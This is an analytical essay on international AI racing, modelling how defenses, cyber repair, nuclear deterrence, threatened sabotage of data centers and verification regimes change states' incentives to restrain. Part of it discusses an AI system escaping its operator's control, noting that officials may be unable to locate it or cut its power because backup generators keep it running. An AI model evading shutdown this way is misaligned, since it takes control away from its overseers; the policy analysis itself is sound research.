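Whether it is better to strike first matters most in a crisis. If the side that strikes first gains a large advantage, DC includes the gains from a surprise attack and CD includes the damage from suffering one. Waiting for clear evidence then becomes dangerous. Bismarck compared preventive war to committing suicide from fear of death, but he also said that no government convinced that war was coming would let its enemy choose the moment. Before 1914, most European leaders expected a short war with limited losses that would favor the attacker, so once war seemed likely, both sides wanted to move first. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favored the defender. Jervis thought that if they had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of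 the enemy's territory.

A weapon can be hard to defend against without giving an advantage to whoever strikes first. During the Cold War, neither superpower could stop the other's nuclear missiles, but neither gained by firing first if the other's submarines would survive to retaliate.

### What defenses do to the running example

A state's own defenses raise its payoff for restraining alone (CD), and its rival's defenses lower its payoff for racing alone (DC). The table shows both changes in the running example at a shared risk of 10 percent. CD rises from 0 to 0.8 and DC falls from 4 to 3.4. Mutual restraint (CC) stays at 3, and mutual racing stays at −0.1 after allowing for the risk.

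| Who has defenses | DC′ | CD′ | Fear | Critical confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 2.6 | −1 | 0.9 | 69% |
| Only the state itself | 2.6 | −0.28 | 0.18 | 31% |
| Only its rival | 2.06 | −1 | 0.9 | 49% |
| Both | 2.06 | −0.28 | 0.18 | 16% |

When only one state builds defenses, cooperation becomes easier for both. The defended state needs 31 percent confidence that its rival will cooperate, down from 69 percent, because it has less to fear. The undefended rival needs 49 percent, because it would gain less by exploiting the defended state. Both figures are below 50 percent, the level above which small doubts can undo cooperation in Acharya and Ramsay's model.

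The payoffs of 0.8 and 3.4 assume that defenses still work against a rival with much better AI. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage, defenses built with weaker systems would fail, and CD would stay near 0. The table also assumes that nobody can use the defenses to attack.

### Defenses against uncontrolled AI

Some defenses would protect people from an AI system that nobody controls, whoever built it. They might include a reliable way to shut the system down, or power grids and hospitals that could keep working while it was loose. These defenses lower K, the cost of the catastrophe, which also changes the payoffs in the game.

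Suppose they cut K from 10 to 2. Temptation in the running example disappears only when the risk exceeds

(4 − 3) ÷ (4 + 2) = 1/6

or about 17 percent, compared with 7 percent before. At a shared risk of 10 percent, racing alone is now worth 3.4, more than the 3 from mutual restraint. The stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma again, because the danger that made each state content with restraint has shrunk.

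Defenses against the rival can counteract this. At a 10 percent risk with K at 2, temptation stays negative if DC falls below about 3.6. Temptation disappears at every level of risk only if DC falls below CC, which is 3. With both kinds of defense in place (DC at 3.4, CD at 0.8 and K at 2), the game is a stag hunt, but the critical confidence is 56 percent, compared with 16 percent when the defenses against the rival are the same and K is still 10.

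Limiting the damage may be worthwhile even if it restarts the race. Lowering K from 10 to 2 raises each state's payoff from a mutual race from −0.1 to 0.7. Suppose that, without damage-limiting defenses, the two states would either both restrain or both race. They would then do better on average without the defenses only if they cooperated more than about 26 percent of the time. A government that doubted its chances of reaching an agreement would have good reason to build the defenses.

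This choice is some way off, at least in the United States. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could cut its electricity quickly and lawfully. Officials might not know where the system was running, and backup generators could keep it going, as they kept data centers going in two recent events when the grid connection failed. If companies won't act voluntarily, a court order is the most realistic route to a shutdown, but the law on such orders is uncertain. The paper considers a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. A more capable system would presumably be harder to stop, so K is probably still close to its full value.

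### Cyberattack and repair

Cybersecurity is the clearest case of AI that might serve defense, since the same kind of system can search for flaws for either an attacker or a defender. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) turns Jervis's question about money into a ratio, R, which is the increase in insecurity from one more unit of the attacker's AI divided by the decrease from one more unit of the defender's. Defense has the advantage when R is below 1, and offense when it is above 1.

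In that model, the attacker's AI strengthens attacks, an effect called amplification, and weakens existing defenses, which adds an "erosion premium" to R. Before either side has invested, there are no AI defenses to erode, so R reflects only amplification. But for any given amount of attacking AI, both parts of R grow as the defender spends more, so an estimate made at the start of an arms race can make defense look better than it will later be. R also counts units of AI, not dollars, so a defender whose units cost more than the attacker's could lose ground even with R below 1.

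*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) examines how a defender should spend its money. In a Stackelberg model, one side commits first and the other responds. Here the defender chooses how fast to discover problems and how fast to repair them, and the attacker then chooses how much effort to make. The paper compares a defender that can improve both rates with one that can improve only discovery.

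When attacks cost only 0.125 in the model's units, the defender that can speed up both discovery and repair spends all its extra money on repair, raising it to 2.4 times the baseline rate. The attacker's expected time in control of the system falls from 0.79 to 0.30, and the defender's total cost, including the extra spending, falls from 6.57 to 4.10. When attacks cost 0.25, this defender improves both rates, but it raises discovery to only 1.21 times the baseline, compared with 2.78 times for a defender that cannot speed up repair. Both have a 58 percent chance of suffering a successful attack, but faster repair makes the attack shorter. Once attacks cost 4 or more, the baseline defenses deter them and neither defender spends more.

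If AI makes attacks cheaper, as many people expect, an AI tool that only found flaws would be a poor defense. Hospitals and utilities would also have to install repairs quickly. The model's parameters are assumptions, so its figures illustrate the choice between finding and repairing flaws but don't measure how vulnerable any real network is.

### How the balance changes with scale

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) studied how the offense-defense balance changes as attackers and defenders both invest more. In their model of attacks on software, growing investment favors the attacker at first, then the defender once investment is high enough.

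Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender are equally likely to find any one of them. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, and the attacker gets in if it finds at least one that the defender missed.

| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Attacker's chance of getting in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

When attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws, attackers benefit at first because they need only one flaw that defenders missed. Once both sides find nearly every flaw, attackers have almost nothing left to exploit. AI that raised the share of flaws each side finds from 10 to 50 percent would hurt defenders, while raising it from 50 to 99 percent would help them greatly.

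This works only if the defender keeps up. If the attacker finds 99 percent of the flaws and the defender still finds only 10 percent, the attacker is almost certain to get in. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this objection to applying Garfinkel and Dafoe's result to organizations with weak security. Large technology firms pay for the best defenses, and their customers share some of the benefit through the devices and cloud services they buy. But many of these customers also run homegrown software and custom infrastructure that need separate investment.

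AI could therefore improve and worsen a state's CD at the same time. A government might secure its military networks, but a rival could still shut down its hospitals or water supply. Its CD would depend on how much the rival could gain by threatening to do so.

The result for software doesn't hold for every technology. As *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) recounts, Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the effect of scale varied greatly between military settings, and that some technologies, such as missiles, probably favor the offense as investment grows.

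The same paper suggests that biology may also favor the offense. In software, attacker and defender look for the same flaws, and a defender who finds one can usually fix it. In biology, an attacker needs a harmful agent and the defender needs a cure, which may be much harder to find. Even a capable AI model for predicting proteins might fail to find a cure for a toxin designed by a somewhat weaker model. So a state could not count on a lead in AI to protect it. If progress in the field then reached a ceiling, the lead would disappear and only the underlying offense-defense balance would matter.

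*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 proposal for deterring dangerous AI projects, also asserts, without measuring it, that attackers have the advantage in bioterrorism. But terrorists are not players in the game. If racing spreads dangerous biological knowledge, the resulting attacks could hit the state that raced, its rival, or both, as a loss of control could. Better vaccines and faster outbreak detection would therefore mostly limit a shared danger, and would have the same side effect as other defenses that lower K.

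### Nuclear retaliation

For states with nuclear weapons, there is a limit to how bad CD can get, and it doesn't depend on any new defense. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to end the vulnerability of cities to nuclear attack. He uses "AGI" broadly, to cover everything from current models to superintelligence.

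Fearon illustrates the effect of nuclear weapons with North Korea, which has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, about 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another protected it. Now its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He thinks an AI lead that brought enormous wealth or excellent drones would not change this, because the defending state could still destroy some of the invader's cities.

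He then considers how AGI might remove that threat. If it could hack into a country's nuclear command system, the country could disconnect the system from outside networks. If it could build a perfect missile shield, which Fearon doubts, a rival could smuggle small nuclear weapons into the shielded country ahead of time, as drugs are smuggled now. A first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon would need a huge number of things to go right at once, and nobody could test it in advance. The defender could use decoys or decide its moves by coin flips, which intelligence alone cannot predict. Fearon also cites Edward Geist's argument that combining data from all the sensors such a strike would need is too hard a computing problem even for a superintelligence.

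Fearon admits that no defense would work against some imagined AGI capabilities. If AGI could brainwash a country's leaders, for example, he isn't sure what anyone could do, though he also isn't sure that nuclear weapons would be among the top five problems in that case.

If he is right, DC is lower and CD higher than advocates of racing suppose, at least between nuclear powers. His argument doesn't cover loss of control, on which he says he has no considered view, so K is unaffected. In the running example, this combination of payoffs favors restraint the most, because defenses reduce the gain from racing without reducing the shared danger. But these defenses don't protect states without nuclear weapons or nuclear allies.

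Governments may not believe Fearon. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do, even if they are wrong. Miles Brundage shares Katzke and Futerman's worry that a state might strike first if it expected to lose its nuclear deterrent. That expectation would bring back the first-strike incentives of 1914 even if AI gave attackers no real advantage. Fearon accepts that if AGI weakened existing nuclear forces, the rush to restore them would be costly and could be dangerous.

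### When protection is a threat

Jervis noted that nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of offense and defense. When each side is safe because it can destroy the other's cities in return, a weapon that protects cities is offensive, because a state that no longer feared retaliation could threaten others freely. This concern was one reason for the agreements limiting anti-ballistic missiles. Some supporters of arms control opposed using such missiles to protect cities but favored using them around missile bases, because protected missiles could still be used to retaliate. Weapons that hunt submarines have the same effect as defending cities if the submarines carry the other side's means of retaliation.

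An AI-designed missile shield, if one were possible, would therefore work very differently from the defenses in the table above. If only one state had it, racing alone might be worth 5 to that state instead of 4, because its rival could no longer retaliate, and restraining alone might be worth −2 to the rival instead of 0. At a shared risk of 10 percent, the shielded state would get 3.5 by racing against a restrained rival, more than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint. The rival's critical confidence would rise from 69 to 87 percent, and the rival would know that the shielded state had a reason to race.

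Protecting AI models from theft raises a similar problem. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely steal an American AI model if it wanted to, and that theft could keep it competitive even if its own industry fell behind. This makes falling behind less frightening for China and getting ahead less valuable for the United States. AI that made software secure would have the opposite effect if American companies used it to guard their models, though using the same tool to protect a power grid would reduce fear. There are still good reasons to guard the models, since terrorists and criminals could also steal them.

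### Threatening sabotage

If states can't defend themselves against a rival's superintelligence, they might stop the rival from building it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each power would threaten to disable any AI project that looked like a bid for dominance, first by covert sabotage or cyberattack and, as a last resort, by bombing data centers. They compare MAIM to nuclear mutual assured destruction and expect something like it to arise without a treaty, because large AI projects are so vulnerable to attack.

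In the running example, the ability to sabotage would act like defense by raising CD. Suppose that the shared risk is 10 percent and that a restrained state has a 50 percent chance of stopping its rival's project before it succeeds. If sabotage works, both states return to mutual restraint, worth 3, and if it fails, the restrained state gets −1, as before. Restraint against a racing rival is then worth 1 on average, well above the −0.1 from joining the race (assuming that two racing states don't sabotage each other).

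Sabotage does less to reduce the temptation to race. The political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND object that a state loses essentially as much by stopping its AI program as by having it sabotaged. In the running example without loss-of-control risk, racing alone is worth 4. If sabotage succeeds half the time and returns the racer to 3, racing alone is still worth 3.5, more than the 3 from restraint. A higher chance of success weakens the temptation but removes it only if success is certain. To deter racing, sabotage has to leave the racer worse off than if it had never started. If sabotage succeeds half the time, the racer would have to lose more than 1 on top of the lost project.

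Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a racing state would have to spend heavily to protect its project, leaving less for research. This spending would reveal its hostile intentions, and its rivals would respond with increasingly severe measures. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence would be useful even if it only slowed a determined racer or steered it away from the most dangerous methods.

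A more basic objection is that states may not know when to act, or may not dare to. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI advances in small steps, none of which clearly calls for a response. A rival might hide its data centers or spread its training across many of them, and companies can rebuild any that are destroyed. The victim could also retaliate. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. In the example above, an expected loss of 1.1 from retaliation would make joining the race as good as sabotage. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reaches similar conclusions about unclear red lines and doubtful threats. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence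 Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a rival's progress is harder to see than the proposal acknowledges.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would prevent an attack, not avenge one, so unlike nuclear deterrence it would not need assured retaliation, or even a known culprit. They propose a specific red line, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems conduct AI research with no human involvement. In most projections, they write, such a process would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. They think a vaguer line can also deter, since no rival has taken down the American power grid by cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly what would bring a nuclear response.

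The power grid is an imperfect comparison, because everyone would know if it were attacked. AI systems may take over research gradually, and a rival would find it hard to tell from outside when humans were no longer needed. If the process took days or weeks, as the critic David Abecassis suggests it might, even a correct judgment could come too late.

Better cyber defenses would also make sabotage harder. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang advise states not to harden their data centers against attack, for much the same reason that the superpowers agreed to limit missile defenses. Mueller, by contrast, lists hardening and concealing AI facilities among the ways to prevent attacks on them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a narrow acceptable range, in which security is strong enough to keep AI models from terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival governments to see progress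 and interfere with it. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

Deterrence by sabotage therefore conflicts with one of the more hopeful uses of defensive AI. If AI makes software nearly flawless, it protects a racing state's data centers as well as a restrained state's infrastructure.

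### Whether anyone can measure the balance

Jervis asked whether defense or offense had the advantage, and scholars have since disagreed about how to define that advantage. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe list several definitions in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. Stephen Van Evera defines the balance as how easy it is to conquer territory. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces, and apply this to whole wars. Stephen Biddle thinks the idea belongs to military operations and that the best defense often gives ground and then counterattacks. Keir Lieber would restrict it to technology, while others include geography, military doctrine and nationalism.

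Even after a weapon has been used in war, it can be unclear whether it favors offense or defense. Jervis recounts that after the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, early analysts concluded that cheap missiles had given defense the advantage, since a $20,000 missile could destroy a $500,000 tank. Closer study cast doubt on this, and he reached no firm judgment. Attackers also use defensive weapons, as when Egypt's advance depended on anti-aircraft missiles that covered its troops.

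*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds the same confusion in cybersecurity. People use "offense-defense balance" to mean the likelihood of attacks, the damage they do, how vulnerable a state is to coercion, or how difficult and expensive an attack is. These can move in different directions. For example, a tool might make attacks more frequent but less harmful. The paper concludes that asking which side has the advantage probably isn't very useful, since the goal either way is to shift the balance further toward defense.

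This is sensible advice for deciding what to fund, but a government deciding whether to restrain itself still needs to know how much it would lose if its rival raced. It can estimate this for one rival and a few kinds of harm without settling whether offense or defense has the advantage in general. Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio helps with part of this estimate. The number of attacks helps less, because thousands of minor intrusions may lower CD less than one that can stop a country's nuclear forces from responding.

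Bressler and his co-authors note that governments have often overestimated the advantage of offense. Japan invaded Korea in 1592, Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, all expecting quick victories, and each ended up in a long war. A government that made the same mistake about AI would overestimate both the value of racing alone and the danger of restraining alone, so it would need more confidence in its rival's restraint before restraining itself.

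The same paper also challenges the assumption that a shift toward offense always makes states worse off. In its model, two identical states divide their income between arms and everything else, and either may attack. The winner takes over the loser's territory and no longer needs arms, while the loser gets nothing from then on. The more a state has to spend on arms in peacetime, the more attractive attacking becomes. Suppose that each state has an income of 1, the issues in dispute are worth 0.5, the other's territory is also worth 0.5, war costs 0.1 and each period counts for 90 percent as much as the one before. A state spending a fifth of its income on arms would attack a peaceful neighbor if its chance of winning were above about 55 percent. If it spent half its income on arms, a 40 percent chance would be enough.

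Bressler and his co-authors find that average welfare follows a U-shape as the advantage shifts from defense to offense. Welfare is highest when defense has a large advantage, because states can keep the peace with few arms. It is lowest when offense has a moderate advantage, because states need heavy arms to deter attack and any wars are long and destructive. Welfare rises again when offense is overwhelming. Although war is then likely, it is quick and leaves one state without a rival. As an example, they cite China's first emperor, Qin Shi Huang, whose nine-year conquest ended more than two centuries of warfare. They stress that strong defense is still best and that peaceful union is better than conquest.

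For AI, the U-shape raises the possibility that defenses could improve enough to prolong a contest but not enough to prevent it. The hopeful case, in which one side wins quickly, is less convincing when the weapon might escape its owner's control, because the winner could still lose everything. The U-shape also averages the outcomes of the winner and the loser. A government deciding whether to hold back would have to consider what happens if it loses, which in this model means getting 0 forever. A more decisive technology makes that outcome more likely if the government's rival attacks first.

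## Distinguishing defensive AI and verifying restraint

Even if governments never agree on whether AI favors attackers or defenders, they can still try to judge whether a rival is building systems for attack or defense. Offense-defense differentiation, the second of Jervis's two military variables, determines whether they can tell. Jervis thought that if the means of protection clearly differed from the means of attack, the security dilemma would almost disappear, because a state could make itself safe without alarming anyone.

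### Weapons that reveal their purpose

Jervis expected three benefits from differentiation wherever defense is at least as strong as offense. States that are content with what they have can recognize one another by the weapons they buy, which gives them a basis for cooperation. They also get a warning, since an aggressor must first build offensive weapons, which usually takes time and is hard to hide. Finally, they can agree to ban the weapons that are useful for attack. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt told a disarmament conference in Geneva that if every nation gave up such weapons, defenses would become impregnable.

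Few treaties of this kind exist. Jervis reasoned that either states don't always want to guarantee each other's security, or they have trouble telling offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that some weapons were clearly one or the other, even if nobody could draw an exact line between them. Jervis agreed with Simon. Forts and fixed guns, for example, can keep an enemy out but can't take territory. Forts can still help an aggressor, though. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could not enter Germany and would change their foreign policies.

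The missile submarine is Jervis's main nuclear example. A land-based missile can destroy a city in retaliation or destroy the other side's missiles in a first strike, so each side's new missiles threaten the other's deterrent. The submarine missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and missile submarines are little help in finding other submarines, so a state that wanted to escape retaliation would need separate forces to hunt them. If both sides relied on missile submarines, each could build as many as it liked without threatening the other, and could show its peaceful aims by not developing the means to hunt the other's submarines. Jervis thought this restraint would be difficult because a state may study submarine hunting to learn how exposed its own submarines are, and its navy may need to hunt ordinary submarines to protect shipping.

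He combined differentiation with the offense-defense balance to get four worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and protection look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors, and crises reward whoever strikes first | A security dilemma, but states with modest demands can all be safe |
| **Attack and protection look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states can act differently from aggressors and get a warning | Doubly stable |

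Jervis thought that most periods of history were closest to a world in which defense has the advantage but is hard to distinguish from offense. Europe's leaders before 1914 overrated offense and saw little difference between offensive and defensive forces. If they had understood the technology they already had, they would have been in a world where defense had the advantage and could be distinguished from offense.

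### Which AI work reveals its purpose

Of the AI work a state might do, repairing the software of a hospital or a power grid comes closest to being purely defensive. The repairs protect the network they are installed in and can't be used to break into anyone else's. But the AI system that found the flaws could search a rival's software just as easily, so a rival that sees the repairs still doesn't know whether the state is keeping a list of flaws to exploit. The state could address this by publishing its repairs, which would help everyone fix the same flaws, including ones it might have wanted to exploit.

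Jervis classed hardening missile silos as purely defensive because it doesn't make a first strike easier. Hardening a data center that trains powerful AI is more ambiguous, since it can also shield a racing project from sabotage.

Safety research poses the same difficulty as research on submarine hunting. A state may want to study dangerous AI systems only to learn how to control them. If its researchers work with existing models and publish their results, rivals have little to fear. But methods that work on today's models may fail on stronger ones, so the researchers have a sincere reason to build stronger models. A racing state would build them too, so an outside observer would have trouble telling safety research from racing.

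General-purpose training is the hardest case. A single training run can produce a model that tutors students, writes software and attacks networks, so Jervis's distinction between offense and defense doesn't help much. *The Manhattan Trap* instead uses a framework by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, which compares technologies that have both military and civilian uses by their distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily others can tell the military uses from the civilian ones. If they can't, they need more intrusive checks. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more an inspector will learn about things unrelated to the agreement. Arms control has the best prospects when distinguishability is high and integration is low.

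Daley (2026) illustrates the framework with missiles and biology in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on lessons from arms control for AI policy. Missile silos are large, stationary and easy to recognize. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. AI as a whole is more like the fermenter, and Katzke and Futerman accept that an attempt to control all of it would probably fail.

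### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

Katzke and Futerman make an exception for superintelligence. They expect such a project to need the largest data centers, filled with recognizable AI chips, which would set it apart from most civilian AI development. It also wouldn't be integrated into the economy, because nobody depends on a system that doesn't exist yet. States could limit what inspectors learn by keeping training clusters away from the computers that run military AI. Other governments could watch the construction by satellite, which would reveal nothing they didn't already know.

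This is convincing for the buildings but less so for the work inside them. Companies train their leading commercial models in very large data centers too, and Daley points out that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. A satellite can show how big a data center is but not what it is computing. An agreement could avoid this problem by counting any training run above a certain amount of computation as racing, whatever its purpose. That rule would make racing distinguishable, but it would also forbid large civilian runs. Katzke and Futerman come close to accepting that consequence, since they would aim a treaty at all frontier general-purpose systems.

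Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that control would be harder if developers could spread a training run over many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computation it needed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) takes as working assumptions that distributed training will lose little efficiency and that algorithms may improve quickly, and concludes that verification would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones. If those assumptions hold, a state could race without building the conspicuous facility on which Katzke and Futerman's argument depends.

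### Inspections that give away too much

If states can't learn enough from outside, they need inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that most arms control fails at this stage. Fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, they reason, because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. But an inspection that confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. A workable agreement must therefore reveal enough to make cheating risky without giving the inspecting side a large military advantage.

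In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret, and its rival could respond with war or its own arms buildup. Suppose the two are dividing something worth 10, and a war would destroy 1 of it, leaving 3 for the state that might arm and 6 for its rival. Arming uses up 0.1 per period and succeeds 20 percent of the time, after which the armed state could expect 7. Each period counts 90 percent as much as the one before. The most the rival can offer in return for restraint is the 1 that a war would destroy. According to their formula, this is enough only if the rival has at least a 61 percent chance of detecting arming in each period. If spies and satellites can achieve that, the two states can make a deal without inspections.

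Suppose they can't, but inspectors would catch arming 80 percent of the time. The inspected state then needs at least 3.82 for honesty to be worthwhile, which leaves at most 6.18 for its rival. If the inspectors learned enough to raise the rival's payoff from war above 6.18, with everything else unchanged, the rival would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. A small leak of military information can therefore ruin a deal that would have left both sides better off.

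Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had banned weapons to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured the world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The most successful agreement of the time limited only the construction of large warships, which spies could count reliably. During the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

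An inspector checking whether an AI training run was below a limit might ask to see a data center's chips, network traffic and the run itself. Daley lists what else this could reveal, including how quickly the country could mobilize its computing power, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organizes its most valuable process. Katzke and Futerman expect states to tolerate some of this exposure because the benefits of controlling superintelligence would be so large. Coe and Vaynman's model partly supports them, since a deal with a larger surplus can hold with a lower chance of detection. But the larger surplus doesn't help if the inspections raise the payoff from war by just as much.

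### What detection does to the game

Detection matters because it takes away the outcome that a racing state hopes for. Let *d* be the probability that a state's racing comes to light in time for its rival to join the race, so that both end up with DD. Two payoffs then change:

DC with detection = (1 − *d*) × DC + *d* × DD

CD with detection = (1 − *d*) × CD + *d* × DD

In the running example with no risk of catastrophe, racing against a restrained rival is now worth 4 − 3*d*. Temptation is 1 − 3*d*, which is negative when *d*, the chance of being caught in time, exceeds 1/3. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a stag hunt. Fear also falls, from 1 to 1 − *d*, because a state that restrains itself is less likely to be left behind.

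The table shows the critical confidence at different levels of detection, with and without a shared 10 percent risk of catastrophe.

| Chance of timely detection | No risk of catastrophe | 10% shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Prisoner's dilemma | 69% |
| 25% | Prisoner's dilemma | 39% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 75% | 17% | 8% |
| 90% | 6% | 3% |

Katzke and Futerman write that verification, unlike a binding commitment, "doesn't change the payoffs of the game". The payoffs of the four outcomes do stay the same, since a state that gets away with racing alone gains as much as before. But verification changes which outcome each move is likely to lead to, as Katzke and Futerman recognize when they add that defection would be visible and would lead to mutual defection. The effect is small in their case because their table already describes a stag hunt. A 50 percent chance of detection would lower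 their critical confidence from 11 percent to about 6 percent. In a prisoner's dilemma, verification determines whether restraint can ever be the better choice.

The rival must also be willing to respond by racing. In a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt it is, because fear is positive, meaning that joining the race is its best reply. In Chicken it may prefer to stay out. With a 5 percent risk from a lone racer and 20 percent from a joint race, a state that caught the other racing would get −0.5 by staying out and −1.2 by joining. The racing state could ignore the threat of a response, so the agreement would need another penalty. Daley suggests penalties that increase in steps, such as stricter inspections and then loss of access to the other side's markets.

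Detection also has to come early enough. If monitors have a 10 percent chance each month of noticing a secret training run, they have a 47 percent chance of catching a six-month run before it ends. If faster chips or better algorithms cut the run to three months, that chance falls to 27 percent. Without any risk of catastrophe, this drop would turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, even though the monthly chance of detection hadn't changed.

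False alarms make restraint less attractive, but Coe and Vaynman's model assumes they don't happen. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a mistaken accusation pushes two restrained states into a race. If *d* is 50 percent and there is no risk of catastrophe, mutual restraint is then worth 2.8 instead of 3, and the critical confidence rises from 50 to 63 percent. With a 10 percent shared risk of catastrophe, it rises only from 20 to 24 percent. More sensitive detectors may therefore not help if they also raise more false alarms.

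### How much of a head start an agreement can survive

A state that breaks an agreement may win even if it is caught, because it started first. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) work out how large this head start can be before an agreement fails. The proposed guarantees use a tamper-resistant processor, attached to an AI chip, to certify what the chip has done or block forbidden uses.

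In their model, mutual restraint is worth 1 to each state. Winning the race safely is worth more, and losing it is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. When one state breaks the agreement, its rival responds as soon as it finds out. Restraint is stable if

value of winning × (1 − probability of catastrophe) × first defector's chance of winning < 1

If defection is detected almost immediately, the first defector has about an even chance of winning. Slower detection gives it a longer head start and better odds.

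| Value of winning | Probability of catastrophe | Highest chance of winning that an agreement can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

Aarne and Petrie use the second row as their main example. They set the value of winning at 1.5, a compromise between states that want as many resources as they can get, for which it might be between 2 and 10, and states that hardly want more than they have. They think hardware guarantees could plausibly detect cheating fast enough to keep the defector's chance of winning below 74 percent. In the last row, where winning is worth 3, an agreement would fail even if detection were immediate, because an even chance of winning would already be worth the risk.

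They also state that restraint is stable, however slow detection is, if the probability of catastrophe is above 1 ÷ (value of winning). But their inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1 ÷ (value of winning). If winning is worth 1.5, the correct threshold is 33 percent and the printed one is 67 percent, which is too strict. If winning is worth 4, the correct threshold is 75 percent and the printed one is 25 percent, so many fragile agreements would wrongly count as stable.

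A state can use the 74 percent limit to decide whether to keep its word only if it is certain that its rival will. To allow for doubt, suppose that two states that break the agreement at the same time have even chances. The critical confidence is then 42 percent if the first defector's chance is 60 percent, and 83 percent if it is 70 percent. Small doubts can undermine cooperation when the critical confidence is above one half. To keep it below that level, detection must be fast enough to hold the first defector's chance to about 62 percent.

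A state that is already ahead has a similar advantage before any agreement exists. Aarne and Petrie think that a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning the race might still join a treaty, given plausible values. In their main example it wouldn't, because racing would be worth 8 percent more to it than mutual restraint. It would join if the probability of catastrophe were above 17 percent, or if the laggard offered concessions worth at least that 8 percent difference.

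In the model, domination by a rival is also as bad as catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, which could make cheating more tempting than it is in the model.

Verification hardware could either report what chips do, leaving states to respond to violations, or block chips from breaking the rules. Reporting keeps the first defector's advantage small, because the other side can quickly turn its own chips to the forbidden work. But both sides would then have a lot of unrestricted computing power, so a breakdown of the agreement could set off a very fast and dangerous race. Blocking forbidden work would prevent most cheating, but a state that found a way around the restriction would face a rival whose chips were still locked. A software flaw might unlock huge numbers of chips at once.

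### What states can check in 2026

Harack and colleagues rated how well states could verify several kinds of AI agreement in 2025 and how well they could after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | The same |
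| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

An agreement to restrain a race belongs in the fourth row. Verifying it would be possible, but only with equipment that doesn't yet exist at the necessary scale.

Some of the physical measures are simple. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes joint monitoring of the gates through which chips enter and leave data centers, and cameras trained on the chips inside, so that nobody can add, remove or modify them unnoticed. It rates gate monitoring as highly feasible within two years and cites the inspection rules of the START nuclear treaty as a precedent. These measures can show that chips are where they should be, but not what the chips are computing.

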